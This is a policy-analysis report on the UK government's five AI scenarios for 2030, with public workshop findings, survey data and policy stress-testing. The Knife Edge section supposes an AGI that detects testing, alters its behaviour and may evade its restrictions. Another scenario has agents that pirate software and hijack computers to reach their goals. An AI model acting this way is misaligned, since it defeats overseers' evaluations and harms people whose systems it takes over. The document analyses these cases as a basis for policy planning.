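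| Automation of mental tasks | Medium | Medium-high | High | High | Medium |
| Automation of physical tasks | Low | Medium-high | Medium-low | Medium | Low |
| UK overall | Medium | Medium-high | Medium | Medium-high | Low |
| Rest of the world | Medium-low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High | Low |

In all five scenarios, the public sector's use of AI is medium-low at most and lower than that of large companies. Officials reading the scenarios would therefore have to imagine regulating, or defending themselves against, a technology that others know better than they do.

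### Unpredictable Advanced AI

In 2025, a conflict disrupts supplies of advanced chips from a key manufacturer. Only the big laboratories can afford what is left, so open source researchers concentrate on systems that need less computing power and training data. Several well-known developers leave the big laboratories to join them because they worry that a few companies have too much power. For some years the open source work produces only useful components. In the late 2020s, one group combines several capable but narrow AI systems with various tools and software to make agents that can plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

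When a user gives an agent a goal, the agent works out a strategy, divides the goal into steps and learns to use whatever software it needs. It puts the goal ahead of avoiding side effects, so some agents pirate software or take over other people's data and computers to finish the job. Most users try to prevent this, but some cause harm by accident and others do so deliberately.

The big laboratories have spent these years building larger models and have not fully anticipated the new design, so they need a few weeks to catch up. Hostile groups have followed the open source work closely since 2025 and can use the agents as soon as they come out, which gives them a head start. The attackers still have the agents after the laboratories catch up, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

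Cyber-attacks on infrastructure and public services become more frequent and severe. By 2030, intelligence agencies know of terrorist groups that are using the agents to develop biological weapons. The new cyber and military capabilities also lead to clashes between blocs of countries, which then find it harder to agree on a response. The big companies had developed reasonable safety measures during the calmer years, but only for their own products.

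The main benefit is scientific. Academics use the agents to develop vaccines for several infectious diseases and to create new materials for storing energy. Start-ups that have skilled staff and are willing to take risks also do very well, while larger, more cautious organisations fall behind.

A few weeks could realistically be long enough for serious harm. The NCSC, the UK's cyber security agency, says the time between disclosing a software flaw and attackers exploiting it has shrunk to days, and that AI will almost certainly reduce it further. Defenders could download the same agents, but that would be little help to a hospital that takes months to install security updates.

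The step from a chip shortage to an open source breakthrough has less support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better algorithms made developers at the frontier of computing power tens of thousands of times more efficient, while smaller developers' gains were closer to the rate of hardware improvement. If that pattern held, a shortage would slow the search for better algorithms and hurt open source developers the most. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly concludes that a developer is unlikely to keep its lead without access to rapidly growing computing power.

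One possible reply is that researchers found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility and suggests that a long shortage could lead to methods that make better use of small training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives an encouraging example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to the frontier although its developers had limited hardware. But the paper also argues that the organisations with the most computing power may be the best placed to find such methods, because they can search more widely and automate the search.

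Some innovations are also out of a small developer's reach even though they take little computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of better ways to divide work between chips. Researchers can develop these without training a whole model, but they need a large number of chips to test them.

All this research is about training models. In the scenario, the breakthrough comes from connecting existing systems, which is much cheaper to try, so the research doesn't rule it out. The scenario also assumes, less plausibly, that the big laboratories overlook the idea. AutoGPT, the early agent that kept getting stuck in loops, was already public in 2023, and the laboratories would have had years to think about what a better version might do.

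The scenario's background is also inconsistent. GO-Science describes the mid-2020s as slightly calmer, with "fewer global shocks" and an economy starting to recover, but the scenario includes a conflict that cuts off a key chipmaker in 2025, which would be a considerable shock.

The particular difficulty for policymakers is whom to regulate, because rules for the big laboratories would not reach the people who make and adapt these agents. GO-Science suggests that laws might need to cover any developer or user, and governments should consider ways to track or shut down open models after release. It does not explain how anyone could shut down a model running on thousands of private computers in different countries.

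### AI Disrupts the Workforce

In this scenario, AI does what its operators expect, and people lose their jobs because of it. It again starts with a shortage of data centre capacity. In 2025, companies worldwide cannot get enough, and the price rises sharply, partly because data centres take so long to plan and build. Developers also fear that they will run out of high-quality text for training.

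AI developers adapt general models to specific jobs. This takes somewhat less computing power, and they can buy or generate data for each job instead of relying on ever more text from the internet. Customers find these specialised products easier to install than general ones, and the products make more money, so the industry concentrates on them. Meanwhile, inflation lasts longer than expected and labour remains expensive compared with AI, so firms start to replace workers.

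Robots and self-driving vehicles also become good enough for widespread use, and developers use the data they collect to improve them further. By 2030, automation has gone furthest in IT, accounting, taxis and freight, and in the biggest companies. Farming, which already used a lot of machinery, automates faster. Construction changes less because it is more heavily regulated, but as other countries change their rules, the industry wants the UK to do the same.

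Productivity rises and many goods and services become cheaper. Company owners, AI developers and a new class of "AI managers", who supervise and adjust the systems, earn more. But overall employment falls, and wages drop significantly for many others. People protest and go on strike, but strikes have little effect on companies that no longer need many workers. In the public sector, stronger unions limit how far AI replaces staff, which is why GO-Science rated adoption there as low.

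Countries race to develop AI before their rivals. Western countries begin to make more of their own advanced chips. That protects them from disruption abroad but makes the blocs less dependent on each other, which GO-Science thought would make conflict more likely.

The economic part of this chain is plausible, because many employers will use a machine that can do a job adequately for less money. GO-Science cited BT's plan to replace about 10,000 jobs with AI by 2030, IBM's pause in hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do, and an OECD estimate that 27% of jobs were at high risk of automation. But jobs at risk won't necessarily be lost. GO-Science also cited an International Monetary Fund analysis in which 52% of UK workers were in occupations that AI could complement. New technology has often created jobs too, and GO-Science accepted that the losses in its scenario might be temporary.

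The progress in robotics is less well explained. In its chapter on evidence, GO-Science called an understanding of the physical world "a key outstanding challenge" for AI, but it doesn't explain in any of the turning points how developers overcome it. Without capable robots, the disruption would fall mainly on office workers. That could still cause a backlash, but taxi and lorry drivers would be at less risk.

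Prices are another weak point, because the shortage of data centres makes AI more expensive while the scenario depends on it being cheap compared with people. Specialised systems could solve this if they saved enough computing power, but "somewhat lower" requirements may not offset a price spike.

Oddly, a shortage of computing power also has opposite effects on small developers in two of the scenarios. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, a lack of chips drives them to invent something better, while in AI Disrupts the Workforce, a lack of data centres prices them out and leaves the technology giants in charge. Either could happen, but GO-Science does not say what would make the difference, so an official who saw a shortage developing could not tell which scenario to prepare for.

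The main policy question is what to do if AI permanently reduces the number of jobs. The UK government paper raises the question of whether the tax system should respond to the large profits from automation, and whether people could work less if the economy needs less labour. A government could instead slow adoption, but it would lose some of the cheaper goods and the tax revenue that might pay for retraining. It would also need rules that cover specialised AI, because rules written only for the most general models would not apply to most of the systems in this scenario.

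### AI "Wild West"

By 2030 in this scenario, criminals use AI on a scale that the authorities struggle to handle. No single system is especially powerful, but free language models can produce large amounts of convincing text that nobody can identify as machine-made. Other tools make long, high-quality videos or copy people's voices and faces. Big laboratories, start-ups, open source developers and companies in authoritarian states all supply AI, so a criminal who cannot use one product can try another.

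In 2025, add-ons for open source language models appear on the dark web, designed for identity theft and phishing. New online platforms for socialising and shopping also open, and their owners take time to work out how to moderate them. Companies from authoritarian states start selling cheap and capable AI services abroad. Some people and businesses in the UK find these useful for everyday tasks, but many others are wary.

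Over the next few years, the big laboratories keep buying successful start-ups, but enough new ones appear to keep the market varied. Authoritarian states gather data from the AI they use at home for public services and surveillance, which helps them make some of the most advanced models. Their commercial products then become a means of espionage. Other countries steal British companies' trade secrets. Hit songs, films and novels made with AI cause disputes over intellectual property. Schools have to teach children who have seen so much AI-generated material that they are confused about what a fact is.

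Mainstream AI companies have fairly effective safety systems, but these do not stop people from misusing other developers' products. Police and prosecutors struggle to pursue offenders in other countries. Democracies might agree on a common approach, but they would still differ from other blocs over the values that developers build into AI.

People get a wide choice of tools for different needs. New digital businesses create some jobs to offset those lost to automation in areas such as computer programming. GO-Science assumed that the automation of mental tasks would be as high as in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, although the technology is much weaker. This is plausible because a lot of office work is routine. Large businesses and the public sector avoid systems from authoritarian states, but those states use AI widely themselves. Adoption is higher in the rest of the world than in the UK.

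Much of this scenario requires only that existing trends continue. Criminals were already using AI to write better phishing emails in 2023. GO-Science noted that an AI-generated image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly caused stock markets to fall that year. Research on computing requirements also supports the idea that older capabilities would spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* reports that the computing power needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000 over the period it covered. The paper warns that this reduction also helps malicious users, though it does not necessarily give them the most advanced technology.

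But GO-Science never explains why the leading laboratories make only moderate progress. The UK government paper listed four things that could make their approach falter: a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from making models larger, a lack of good training data, or weak demand. None of the three turning points in AI "Wild West" is on that list. In its policy advice, GO-Science refers to a world where development "slows down" and smaller or non-American firms catch up, but again gives no cause. The diverse market requires such a slowdown, though the wave of fraud could happen without one, because criminals would have cheap tools even if the best models had moved far ahead.

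The success of the authoritarian states is also doubtful. Surveillance data should help developers build systems that recognise faces or track behaviour, but it is less clear how the data would improve a model that writes code or answers scientific questions.

GO-Science asks whether the authorities will need AI of their own to cope with so many offences. AI enforcement might be the only way to keep up, but even occasional mistakes could lead to many people being wrongly accused. It would also be difficult to hold so many suppliers to UK standards when some are tiny and others are abroad. If compliance is expensive, only big companies will be able to afford it, and the public will lose the variety that is this scenario's main benefit.

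### Advanced AI on a Knife Edge

Shortly before 2030, a large technology company launches a service it calls AGI. Many people are sceptical, but the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can work on one task for days or weeks and set its own intermediate goals, with little or no human oversight. It can do almost any task without specific training, and it can control robots. There is convincing evidence that it might be able to improve itself rapidly, although safety measures have contained this so far.

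Four developments in 2025 lead to this point. Researchers discover a new model architecture, which calms fears that larger models will stop getting much better. Competition between the leading laboratories speeds up their work. Companies that make people redundant perform worse than companies that use AI to help their staff. AI also drives a major medical breakthrough, and the public warms to the technology.

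As a result, life is good for many people in the late 2020s. They have advanced personal assistants, the economy is growing, and some employers have introduced a shorter working week. There are few net job losses. Most people can afford the new system, but the company keeps the model itself secret and spends heavily on protecting it from hackers. Other leading laboratories are close behind, while start-ups and open source developers are much further behind.

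Nothing has gone badly wrong by 2030, but people worry that they wouldn't know if something were about to. The AI system has passed all the agreed checks, but it has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. Evaluators also fear that it can tell when it is being tested and change its behaviour. If so, good results are weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use. It might evade its restrictions, then train itself or rewrite its own code. Some researchers think this could lead to an uncontrolled superintelligence, with catastrophic effects if it had access to critical systems. Even a fully obedient system could be very dangerous if the wrong people got hold of it.

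By this time, AI is so embedded in the economy that people cannot easily stop using it. GO-Science adds that they may have lost important skills by relying on it, which would make a shutdown even more painful.

In this UK government scenario, governments and companies discuss cooperating on safety throughout the 2020s and make some progress. But they cannot agree on what to do about the new systems, and some people think the big companies' power hinders global regulation. In 2030, countries and companies compete for position in a new "dash for AI".

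The argument about testing is the strongest part of this scenario. The problem arises if the system is very general and can recognise when someone is testing it, even if it is not hostile. More tests of the same sort would not help much, because the system could recognise those too.

The scenario's explanation of how AGI is reached is much weaker. GO-Science does not say what the new architecture is or why researchers find it in 2025. The scenario also includes a new architecture, more data and more computing power together, which avoids the experts' dispute over which of them AGI would need.

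The favourable labour market is also hard to reconcile with AI Disrupts the Workforce, where less general systems cause widespread unemployment because they cost less than people. To explain it, GO-Science relies on the finding that companies do better when they keep their staff, but admits that it is "unclear how long this will last". A system that needs little or no supervision would seem to remove much of that advantage. The AGI does arrive so late that its main effects on jobs are still to come in 2030, which makes the difference between the scenarios easier to explain. It is also rather optimistic to expect one medical breakthrough to keep the public enthusiastic while AI changes so much else.

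GO-Science describes overall adoption as "very high" and only slightly lower among smaller firms. Yet it rates adoption among start-ups as medium-low, below their level in any other scenario, including AI Disappoints. It gives no reason, and price alone cannot explain the difference if most people can afford the system.

This scenario has the greatest potential benefits of the five. They include economic growth, better healthcare and more free time, and perhaps faster progress on fusion energy and carbon capture. In the meantime, AI's huge electricity needs might increase the use of fossil fuels.

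The most distinctive policy question is how to withdraw a system that people already depend on. GO-Science recommends that developers design ways to recall and contain their models well before anyone needs them. It also recommends that evaluators either find a method that does not require testing every use or keep testing for long enough after release. Both recommendations are sensible, but continued testing only helps if someone can still act on the results.

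### AI Disappoints

In 2025, several high-profile AI systems are late because their developers cannot make them accurate enough. Investors rapidly withdraw their money, which causes a brief financial crisis. Many start-ups go out of business, and the big technology companies gain market share. The media ridicule AI companies for promising too much, which discourages investors and customers.

The technology keeps improving, but slowly. By 2030, AI is better at tasks such as writing text but still makes mistakes where facts matter. It struggles with complex reasoning and high-quality video, and usually needs close supervision. Semi-autonomous agents exist, but only some organisations have managed to use them. Others have unsuitable data or lack the staff to fix it.

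Less investment slows progress, which gives investors another reason to leave. Many AI researchers despair because they think they could fix the remaining problems with more money. But investors have become more interested in fusion energy and quantum computing, where there have been some advances.

Slow progress gives safety researchers time to make several breakthroughs and lets organisations introduce AI more carefully, and most people's jobs stay the same. Criminals still use AI against vulnerable people, and inaccurate or biased systems make bad decisions about others. Some businesses avoid mentioning the AI in their products in case it hurts sales. By 2030, better systems are spreading quietly through ordinary software, and the lack of scrutiny lets online addiction and polarisation get worse.

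Countries become more willing to cooperate in the late 2020s, mainly because climate change worsens, but also because some harm from AI has become serious enough to require action. GO-Science thought a slowdown could make it easier to agree on AI rules or lead governments to neglect the subject. The UK is short of technical skills and may urgently need skilled migrants.

GO-Science explains slow progress more fully here than in AI "Wild West". The scenario includes two of the conditions in the UK government paper, a shortage of good data and weak demand. Some evidence supported both the scenario's fall in investment and its slow adoption. Global corporate investment in AI fell by about 30% between 2021 and 2022, although the long-term trend was upwards. In a survey that GO-Science cited, 81% of UK businesses said they had no plans to adopt AI in the next three months.

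The loop between money and progress is plausible, but it would not necessarily last until 2030. If more funding could fix the problems, a rich company might pay for the work while its rivals were cutting back. The advances in fusion and quantum computing help to prevent this by giving investors something else to fund. They are a convenient addition, since AI's failure would not cause them.

GO-Science is also unclear about who gains from the slump. It writes that the crash strengthens the big technology companies, but also that their setbacks give open source developers a chance to catch up. Both could be true for a while, but GO-Science notes elsewhere that open source work often depends on these companies. If they cut their budgets, they might release fewer models for others to build on.

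The UK has had weak productivity growth for years, and in this scenario a government that had counted on AI to improve it would need another plan. GO-Science suggests removing obstacles to using existing AI, including the lack of skills. It also asks whether the UK should maintain its AI skills and infrastructure through the slump, in case progress picks up again in the 2030s. Doing so would risk public money after private investors had given up. Regulators would also have to find AI in products whose makers no longer call it AI.

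## What members of the public made of the scenarios

GO-Science also commissioned the research company Thinks to run workshops on how people outside government and the AI industry would react to the five futures. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that worked on the responsible use of data and AI, supported the work. Thinks brought together 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions of AI, in three locations. GO-Science did not name the locations, give the dates or explain how Thinks recruited people. The workshops probably took place in the second half of 2023, after GO-Science had drafted the scenarios and before it finished the full report.

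### The two workshops

Each person attended two workshops, the first of them face to face. Facilitators began by finding out what participants already understood about AI. They then asked them to weigh up four factors in the UK's future with AI, which they defined roughly as follows:

- Safety: how likely a system is to make mistakes or be misused.
- Capability: how many types of task it can do. A more capable system is also more accurate and needs less human oversight.
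- Use: how many different types of people and organisations use AI.
- Constraints: anything that could slow AI down, including stricter regulation, stronger laws and less access to data and powerful computers.

The four ranked factors roughly match four of the five critical uncertainties behind the scenarios. The ranking left out the fifth, the geopolitical context. GO-Science added laws and regulation to the constraints factor so that participants could discuss them, but that factor then covered both safety laws and chip shortages, which people might feel very differently about.

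Participants then went through the five scenarios, using summaries and other prompts. They discussed the opportunities and risks in each and whether it could happen, then returned to the four factors.

The second workshop was online. Participants reviewed the researchers' analysis of the first one, decided which risks and opportunities mattered most, and discussed who should do what about them. Thinks recorded every session and sorted the notes by theme.

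The two sessions gave people more time to learn and reflect than an ordinary focus group would. They were not a full deliberative exercise, in which participants study a subject until they become what GO-Science calls "informed citizens".

### Reactions to the five futures

Participants liked AI Disappoints best. It didn't frighten them as the other scenarios did, and one person summed it up as "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Their main worry was that people would waste money developing and buying AI, though some thought this was worth it to avoid the risks. Some called the scenario ideal because it combined high safety with high constraints, although nobody in the scenario chooses to hold AI back for the sake of safety.

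Participants disagreed about whether the AI Disappoints scenario was realistic. Some remembered earlier technologies that had not lived up to the hype, while others expected society to keep pushing for the next big thing.

Participants had much less doubt about AI Disrupts the Workforce. They saw both the job losses and the public backlash as inevitable, although a few thought these would only be "teething problems". They expected business owners and AI developers to gain more than the general public, and thought older workers and people with no clear way to retrain would suffer most. They also predicted higher welfare spending, worse mental health and more unrest. To deal with this, they wanted the government to regulate companies and help people retrain, using profits from AI.

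Some members of the public could not see how the economy would grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. GO-Science offered an answer in one of its 2026 scenarios, where luxury spending and an investment boom keep the economy growing despite mass unemployment.

Participants also found Unpredictable Advanced AI largely plausible, and some felt it was already beginning. They valued the prospect of better medicine, but one person thought terrorists might kill more people with the technology than doctors could save, and objected to everyone being able to use it. Others distrusted the way companies develop and test AI. Participants thought this future would be frightening and chaotic, and wanted tight constraints.

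Members of the public considered the AI "Wild West" scenario somewhat plausible if the government regulated AI badly. They liked the variety of products and imagined a watch that could detect a heart attack and call an ambulance. But they worried about sophisticated fraud that the police would struggle to control, and felt powerless over what companies and governments might do. One person expected access to the better versions to depend on who could afford them.

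Participants disagreed about whether Advanced AI on a Knife Edge was plausible, though some thought it quite likely given the speed of progress. They may also have expressed fear more openly about this scenario than about the others. They recognised that the benefits could be large but found them hard to picture. They talked about losing their autonomy and becoming inferior to machines, as well as more familiar problems such as cyber-attacks and misuse of data.

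The wording may have added to that fear. The full scenario describes a system that may be too general for anyone to test in every use, but GO-Science's table summarising participants' views describes one that may be able to "bypass safety systems". One participant used almost the same words, warning that AI could get smarter than people and "bypass security". If Thinks showed participants the table's wording, it presented a more definite danger than the full scenario does.

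### Safety, jobs and who should act

The clearest finding was that participants put safety first. They accepted that this might mean less capable AI or fewer people using it, and they saw constraints mainly as a way to make AI safer, but they did not want AI to be so limited that it was useless. They wanted safety measures established first, then a slow move towards more capable systems and wider use.

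They also saw that the factors affect each other. More capable AI might be both safer and more useful, but more useful AI might also spread more easily to people who would abuse it.

This ranking is less informative than it seems because, given the definition of safety, anyone who put another factor first would have been saying that they cared less about mistakes and misuse. Participants also didn't have to say what they would give up for safety. They might answer differently if they had to choose between an extra year of testing and earlier access to a new cancer drug.

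The definition of safety also left out one of participants' greatest fears. The AI Disrupts the Workforce scenario has the highest possible safety score, yet participants expected it to bring mass unemployment and inequality. A minister who thought the public's only demand was "safety first" could meet every technical standard and still face the backlash that participants thought inevitable.

Participants found risks easier to imagine than benefits. They worried about unemployment, unfairness, crime, and people losing social connections, skills and control over their own lives. They also named benefits, including higher productivity, economic growth and new jobs for younger people, but some doubted that these would arrive. They suspected that big corporations would take most of the gains, and thought that more efficient businesses would not necessarily improve people's lives if people kept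 bad habits such as not exercising.

Members of the public held the government and regulators responsible for safe AI and for protecting jobs, because they did not expect profit-driven businesses to act on their own. They supported some quite radical measures, including stopping companies from making employees redundant and using taxes to help people whose jobs AI had replaced. They thought organisations that use AI should follow the rules and be open about what they do, schools and universities should keep the curriculum up to date, and individuals should make an effort to learn about AI.

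GO-Science drew three messages for policymakers from the discussions of priorities, risks and opportunities, and all three included advice on communicating with the public. The advice is reasonable, but participants had asked for regulation and protection from redundancy, which better communication would not provide.

### What 32 people can show

GO-Science acknowledged that the project's deadlines had made the exercise faster and smaller than it would have liked, which limited the breadth and depth of the opinions it could gather. The experts it consulted agreed that the government would need large-scale public deliberation to inform AI safety rules.

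Workshops like these can show how people reason, such as why someone might prefer a future in which AI fails, but not how many people in the UK would agree. GO-Science gave no counts even for the 32 participants, instead using terms such as "some" and "a small number".

The choice of deliberately difficult scenarios is a bigger problem for the finding about risks and benefits, although participants were already more worried than excited when they arrived. Comparing their priorities before and after they saw the scenarios might have helped to show how much the scenarios added to their worry. Thinks collected both sets of views, but GO-Science did not report them separately.

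The introduction may also have influenced what participants said about regulation. Facilitators told them that the scenarios focused on risks that could arise without new AI rules. The facilitators were right to explain this, but it's not surprising that participants asked for new rules after being shown five troubled futures without them.

### What larger surveys found

Surveys that didn't use the scenarios can help check these findings. The science ministry (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 or over across the UK between November 2025 and March 2026 for its Public Engagement Survey. It chose addresses at random and let people answer online or on paper. Only about 21% of the adults at those addresses responded, so the sample may still differ from the population.

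The questionnaire asked about benefits and concerns in much the same way. DSIT gave people a list of 13 possible "benefits of people using AI in society" and asked them to tick all that applied. It then asked which of another 13 things "concerns you about the use of AI". People could also add their own answers or choose none.

Many more respondents ticked the main concerns than the main benefits. The most common concerns were inaccurate information (74%), privacy and security (69%) and loss of jobs (63%). More than half also ticked false information, deliberately misleading images or videos, and harm to people's ability to think. No benefit was ticked by as many as half, and the most common were easier access to information or advice (47%), freeing up time (45%) and more efficient workplaces (40%). Only 3% had no concerns, while 11% saw no benefits.

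This suggests that the difficult scenarios were not the only reason workshop participants dwelt on risks. The two questions aren't perfectly comparable, though, because people need little reason to be concerned that a chatbot might be wrong. People can also have many concerns about AI without being hostile to it. When DSIT asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), 58% chose a score from 4 to 7. Only 8% gave the lowest score and 2% the highest.

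The survey also suggests that the workshop discussions of benefits may not have been typical. Medicine was prominent in them, partly because Thinks included it in the prompts. In the survey, better diagnosis and treatment was not among the three most common benefits overall, and came first only among people aged 75 to 84. DSIT's list of concerns included AI "evolving to the point that it cannot be controlled", but this was not among the six most common answers. People may worry more about losing control of AI after somebody has described such a future to them.

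On regulation, the survey supports the workshop findings more directly. DSIT asked how far people agreed that "Government legislation for AI is needed to" achieve each of four aims:

| Aim of the legislation | Strongly agree | Tend to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI systems safer | 59% | 21% |
| Improve transparency about AI system development | 55% | 23% |
| Prevent AI replacing jobs | 50% | 21% |
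| Reduce bias in AI systems | 49% | 22% |

About seven in ten people in DSIT's survey wanted legislation to protect jobs, which makes the workshop participants' demands look less unusual. Slightly more wanted it for safety. But DSIT didn't mention any drawbacks, such as higher prices or slower progress, and people readily agree with a worthwhile aim when no drawbacks are apparent. DSIT also didn't ask them to choose between safety and capability, so the survey can't confirm the workshop ranking.

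An earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents found similar support for regulation. 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). The figure in 2023 was 62%. NatCen found that people across the political spectrum shared this view. The fieldwork took place in November 2024, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. The researchers paid particular attention to groups that surveys often miss, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) lists as people with low digital skills, people on lower incomes, and Black and Asian people.

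People may want the government to act without trusting it. In DSIT's 2026 survey, only 38% of people had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in ministers and MPs to give accurate information about science and technology, compared with 75% for scientists at universities. If policymakers follow the advice to communicate better about AI, they may do well to leave the communication to people the public trusts more.

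### No public test in 2026

GO-Science does not appear to have tested the 2026 scenarios with the public. The methods it describes are desk research, workshops and peer review, and its acknowledgements name 13 government bodies and 16 outside experts but no public participants. It relied on published surveys for evidence on public opinion, including one by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

Existing surveys were cheaper and gave GO-Science far larger samples than 32 people. But general surveys can't show how people would react to a particular future, and GO-Science had written that public trust might prove one of the most important factors in how widely people adopt AI. The government could have involved members of the public, since its *AI skills for life and work stakeholder engagement report* mentions draft scenarios that researchers developed with them for another project.

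The new set would also have allowed a better test than the old one because it includes a mostly favourable scenario, Augmented Growth. Researchers could have used it to check whether people still found the risks easier to picture when events were going well.

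## How departments were meant to test policy, and what they did

GO-Science recommended three exercises to officials who wanted to use the 2023 scenarios. In backcasting, a team decides what future it wants and works back to the present. In stress-testing, it checks a policy against all five scenarios. The third exercise tests a plan against a sudden shock. All three come from the government's Futures Toolkit and are structured discussions, so a policy team can run them without building a model.

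### Backcasting

Officials first agree on what they want 2030 to look like. A team working on national AI strategy, which might influence most parts of the future, writes a short new scenario, since nobody would choose any of the existing five. A team with narrower powers keeps the five scenarios and rewrites only the parts the UK could change. For example, the UK has little control over how capable the world's best models become, but it can affect how many British workers know how to use them.

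The team then builds a timeline backwards from 2030, asking what would have to happen at each point. Suppose it wants every hospital to be able to check an AI diagnostic tool before using it. Hospitals might need trained staff by 2028, so the courses would have to start in 2027 and be funded in 2026. To turn the timeline into a roadmap, officials link the steps that depend on each other, then separate those they control from those they can only influence. A team can also work back from a future it wants to avoid, which gives it a list of warning signs.

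According to GO-Science, working backwards helps people stop assuming that today's conditions are permanent. Its template had columns for "Now", "Next year", 2025, 2027 and 2030, and was already dated when it was first made public in April 2025, because "Now" and 2025 had become the same period.

Backcasting also requires a choice that officials may not have the authority to make. They can't plan a route to a good future until someone decides, for instance, whether powerful models should be freely available in it. Although the 2026 set includes a mostly favourable future, GO-Science still asks teams to describe a future of their own, or the outcomes they would want in every scenario. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) instead describes the exercise as choosing a desirable scenario and working back from it.

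### Stress-testing

A stress test starts with a policy written as one sentence: "That we do xxx to achieve YYY". It is important to include the aim, because a policy can run smoothly and achieve nothing. The team then answers four questions about the policy in each scenario:

- What makes it easier or harder to deliver?
- Do people in 2030 consider it a success or a failure, and why?
- Who benefits, who doesn't, and who is worse off?
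- What would the team need to start, stop, change or continue doing now for the policy to achieve its aim?

This produces a grid of 20 answers. Officials look across it for actions they must take soon whatever happens, and for developments they should monitor and adapt to. A policy that works in every scenario is resilient. If a policy works in only one, GO-Science wants officials to ask how confident they are that they can bring that scenario about.

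In 2026, GO-Science added some broader prompts. Officials should ask what they would need to measure to know which future is approaching, and whether their own proposal makes one more likely. They should also consider how the scenarios would read to people in other countries or people who provide public services, who might prefer a different future.

### Shocks

The scenarios develop over several years, but a single event can wreck a plan. GO-Science therefore suggested testing plans against three types of shock:

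- A policy that officials expect to work fails. For example, an AI system passes all the agreed checks, but it is too general for the checks to cover everything it can do.
- A trend that they expect to continue stops. Big technology companies usually catch up when a rival gets ahead, but this time they don't.
- Something happens that they did not expect. This can be good news, such as universal support for the same safety standards.

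Officials can invent their own shocks or use the "wildcards" from the evidence chapter. They ask whether the shock would make any scenario more or less likely, how it would change conditions in each, and whether they could respond. They should finish with contingency plans.

This can reveal weaknesses that a stress test misses. A testing regime might cope with all five scenarios as long as companies give the testers access to their models. A team that considers what would happen if the leading company withdrew access might decide to require access by law.

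### One rule in five scenarios

GO-Science published the stress-testing grid blank, so the worked example below was written for this report. The proposed UK rule would require the original developer of an AI model to test it for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before release, to prevent serious harm to people in the UK. It would place no duties on anyone else. The rule is attractive because developers know their models best and there are few of them at the frontier.

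In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, a company could obey a rule requiring tests before release and still release something dangerous. The rule seems to suit the scenario, because one big company makes the most advanced system, keeps the model secret and can easily afford the tests. But the system has already passed every agreed check, and people are worried about what the checks missed. The rule would have to continue after release, with monitoring and a reliable way to withdraw the system. Organisations that depend on the system would also need a fallback, because ministers would hesitate to order a withdrawal that brought hospitals to a halt. A foreign company might not offer the system in the UK, which would then lose the benefits.

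In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the rule is just as easy to enforce, since the technology giants own the models and control access to them. Their systems do what operators expect and would probably pass. The harm comes from businesses that use AI to make decisions about people without checking it for bias. A developer can test a model in general but can't see how an employer uses it to rank job applicants, so the employer would need duties as well. No version of the rule would help people who lose their jobs to AI, who need a different policy, such as retraining or tax changes.

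The rule makes little difference in the AI Disappoints scenario. Few models have dangerous abilities, and the big companies can comply, although the cost might put some start-ups that have already lost their investors out of business. People are harmed mainly by inaccurate decisions, and many of the systems in use are simple ones that nobody calls AI. A rule aimed at the makers of advanced models would miss these systems, but a duty on the organisation that makes the decision would apply whatever the software was called.

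In the AI "Wild West" scenario, the mainstream companies already have fairly good safeguards, so the rule would mostly add paperwork. Honest small developers would have to pay for tests, while criminals would ignore the rule and use illegal add-ons or services from abroad. The government could make British sellers responsible for the foreign AI they supply. That would protect ordinary customers but do nothing about fraud, which needs better policing.

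The rule fails most clearly in the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario, where autonomous agents combine several narrow systems, each of which could be harmless by itself. Every original developer might therefore pass, and the group that combines the components might have no duties. Extending the rule to anyone who substantially modifies or combines models would cover that group and might lead it to test the agents before publishing them. The extension would not stop hostile users once the agents were published. It might also deter volunteers, and GO-Science notes that open source developers are still building important parts of widely used software and cyber security systems.

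This exercise led to three amendments. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each would help prevent the main harms in each scenario.

| Amendment | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must monitor models after release and be able to withdraw them | Little | Some | Little | Much | Little |
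| Anyone who substantially modifies or combines models has the same duties as the original developer | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little |
| Organisations must check the AI they use for important decisions or essential services, and have a fallback | Some | Much | Little | Much | Much |

The duty on organisations that use AI works best across the scenarios. It would help a lot in three scenarios, and in Unpredictable Advanced AI it might prevent some of the accidents. However, extra duties could discourage organisations from using AI, which would matter most in AI Disappoints, where the UK is short of productivity growth and needs more organisations to adopt the technology. The duty should therefore cover only serious matters such as medical treatment, recruitment or the power supply.

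Another team might fill in the table differently. Counting the scenarios in which an amendment helps also gives each one equal weight, although they differ in likelihood and seriousness. A rule that failed in AI Disappoints might leave some people with unfair decisions, while in Unpredictable Advanced AI, terrorists are trying to make biological weapons.

### "Low regret" actions

GO-Science also looked for actions worth taking in any of the scenarios. Its summary lists three: reducing bias in AI, improving people's AI skills and awareness, and strengthening international collaboration. The concluding chapter adds technical safety, which includes understanding how models work internally, finding out whether they have particular abilities, and making safeguards harder to get round. GO-Science did not explain why the summary omits this.

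The case for reducing bias is that people won't make full use of systems they consider unfair. GO-Science thought this was true even if a system was in fact fair, so developers might have to make a system fair and also show people that it is.

AI skills would help in every scenario, but the skills needed differ, so a minister with a limited training budget still has to choose which scenario to prepare for. If the best models are open source, more people need to know how to adapt them. In AI "Wild West", people need help to recognise AI-generated content. In AI Disappoints, organisations are short of data and software engineers who can connect AI to their old IT systems. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, people might forget how to do things without AI.

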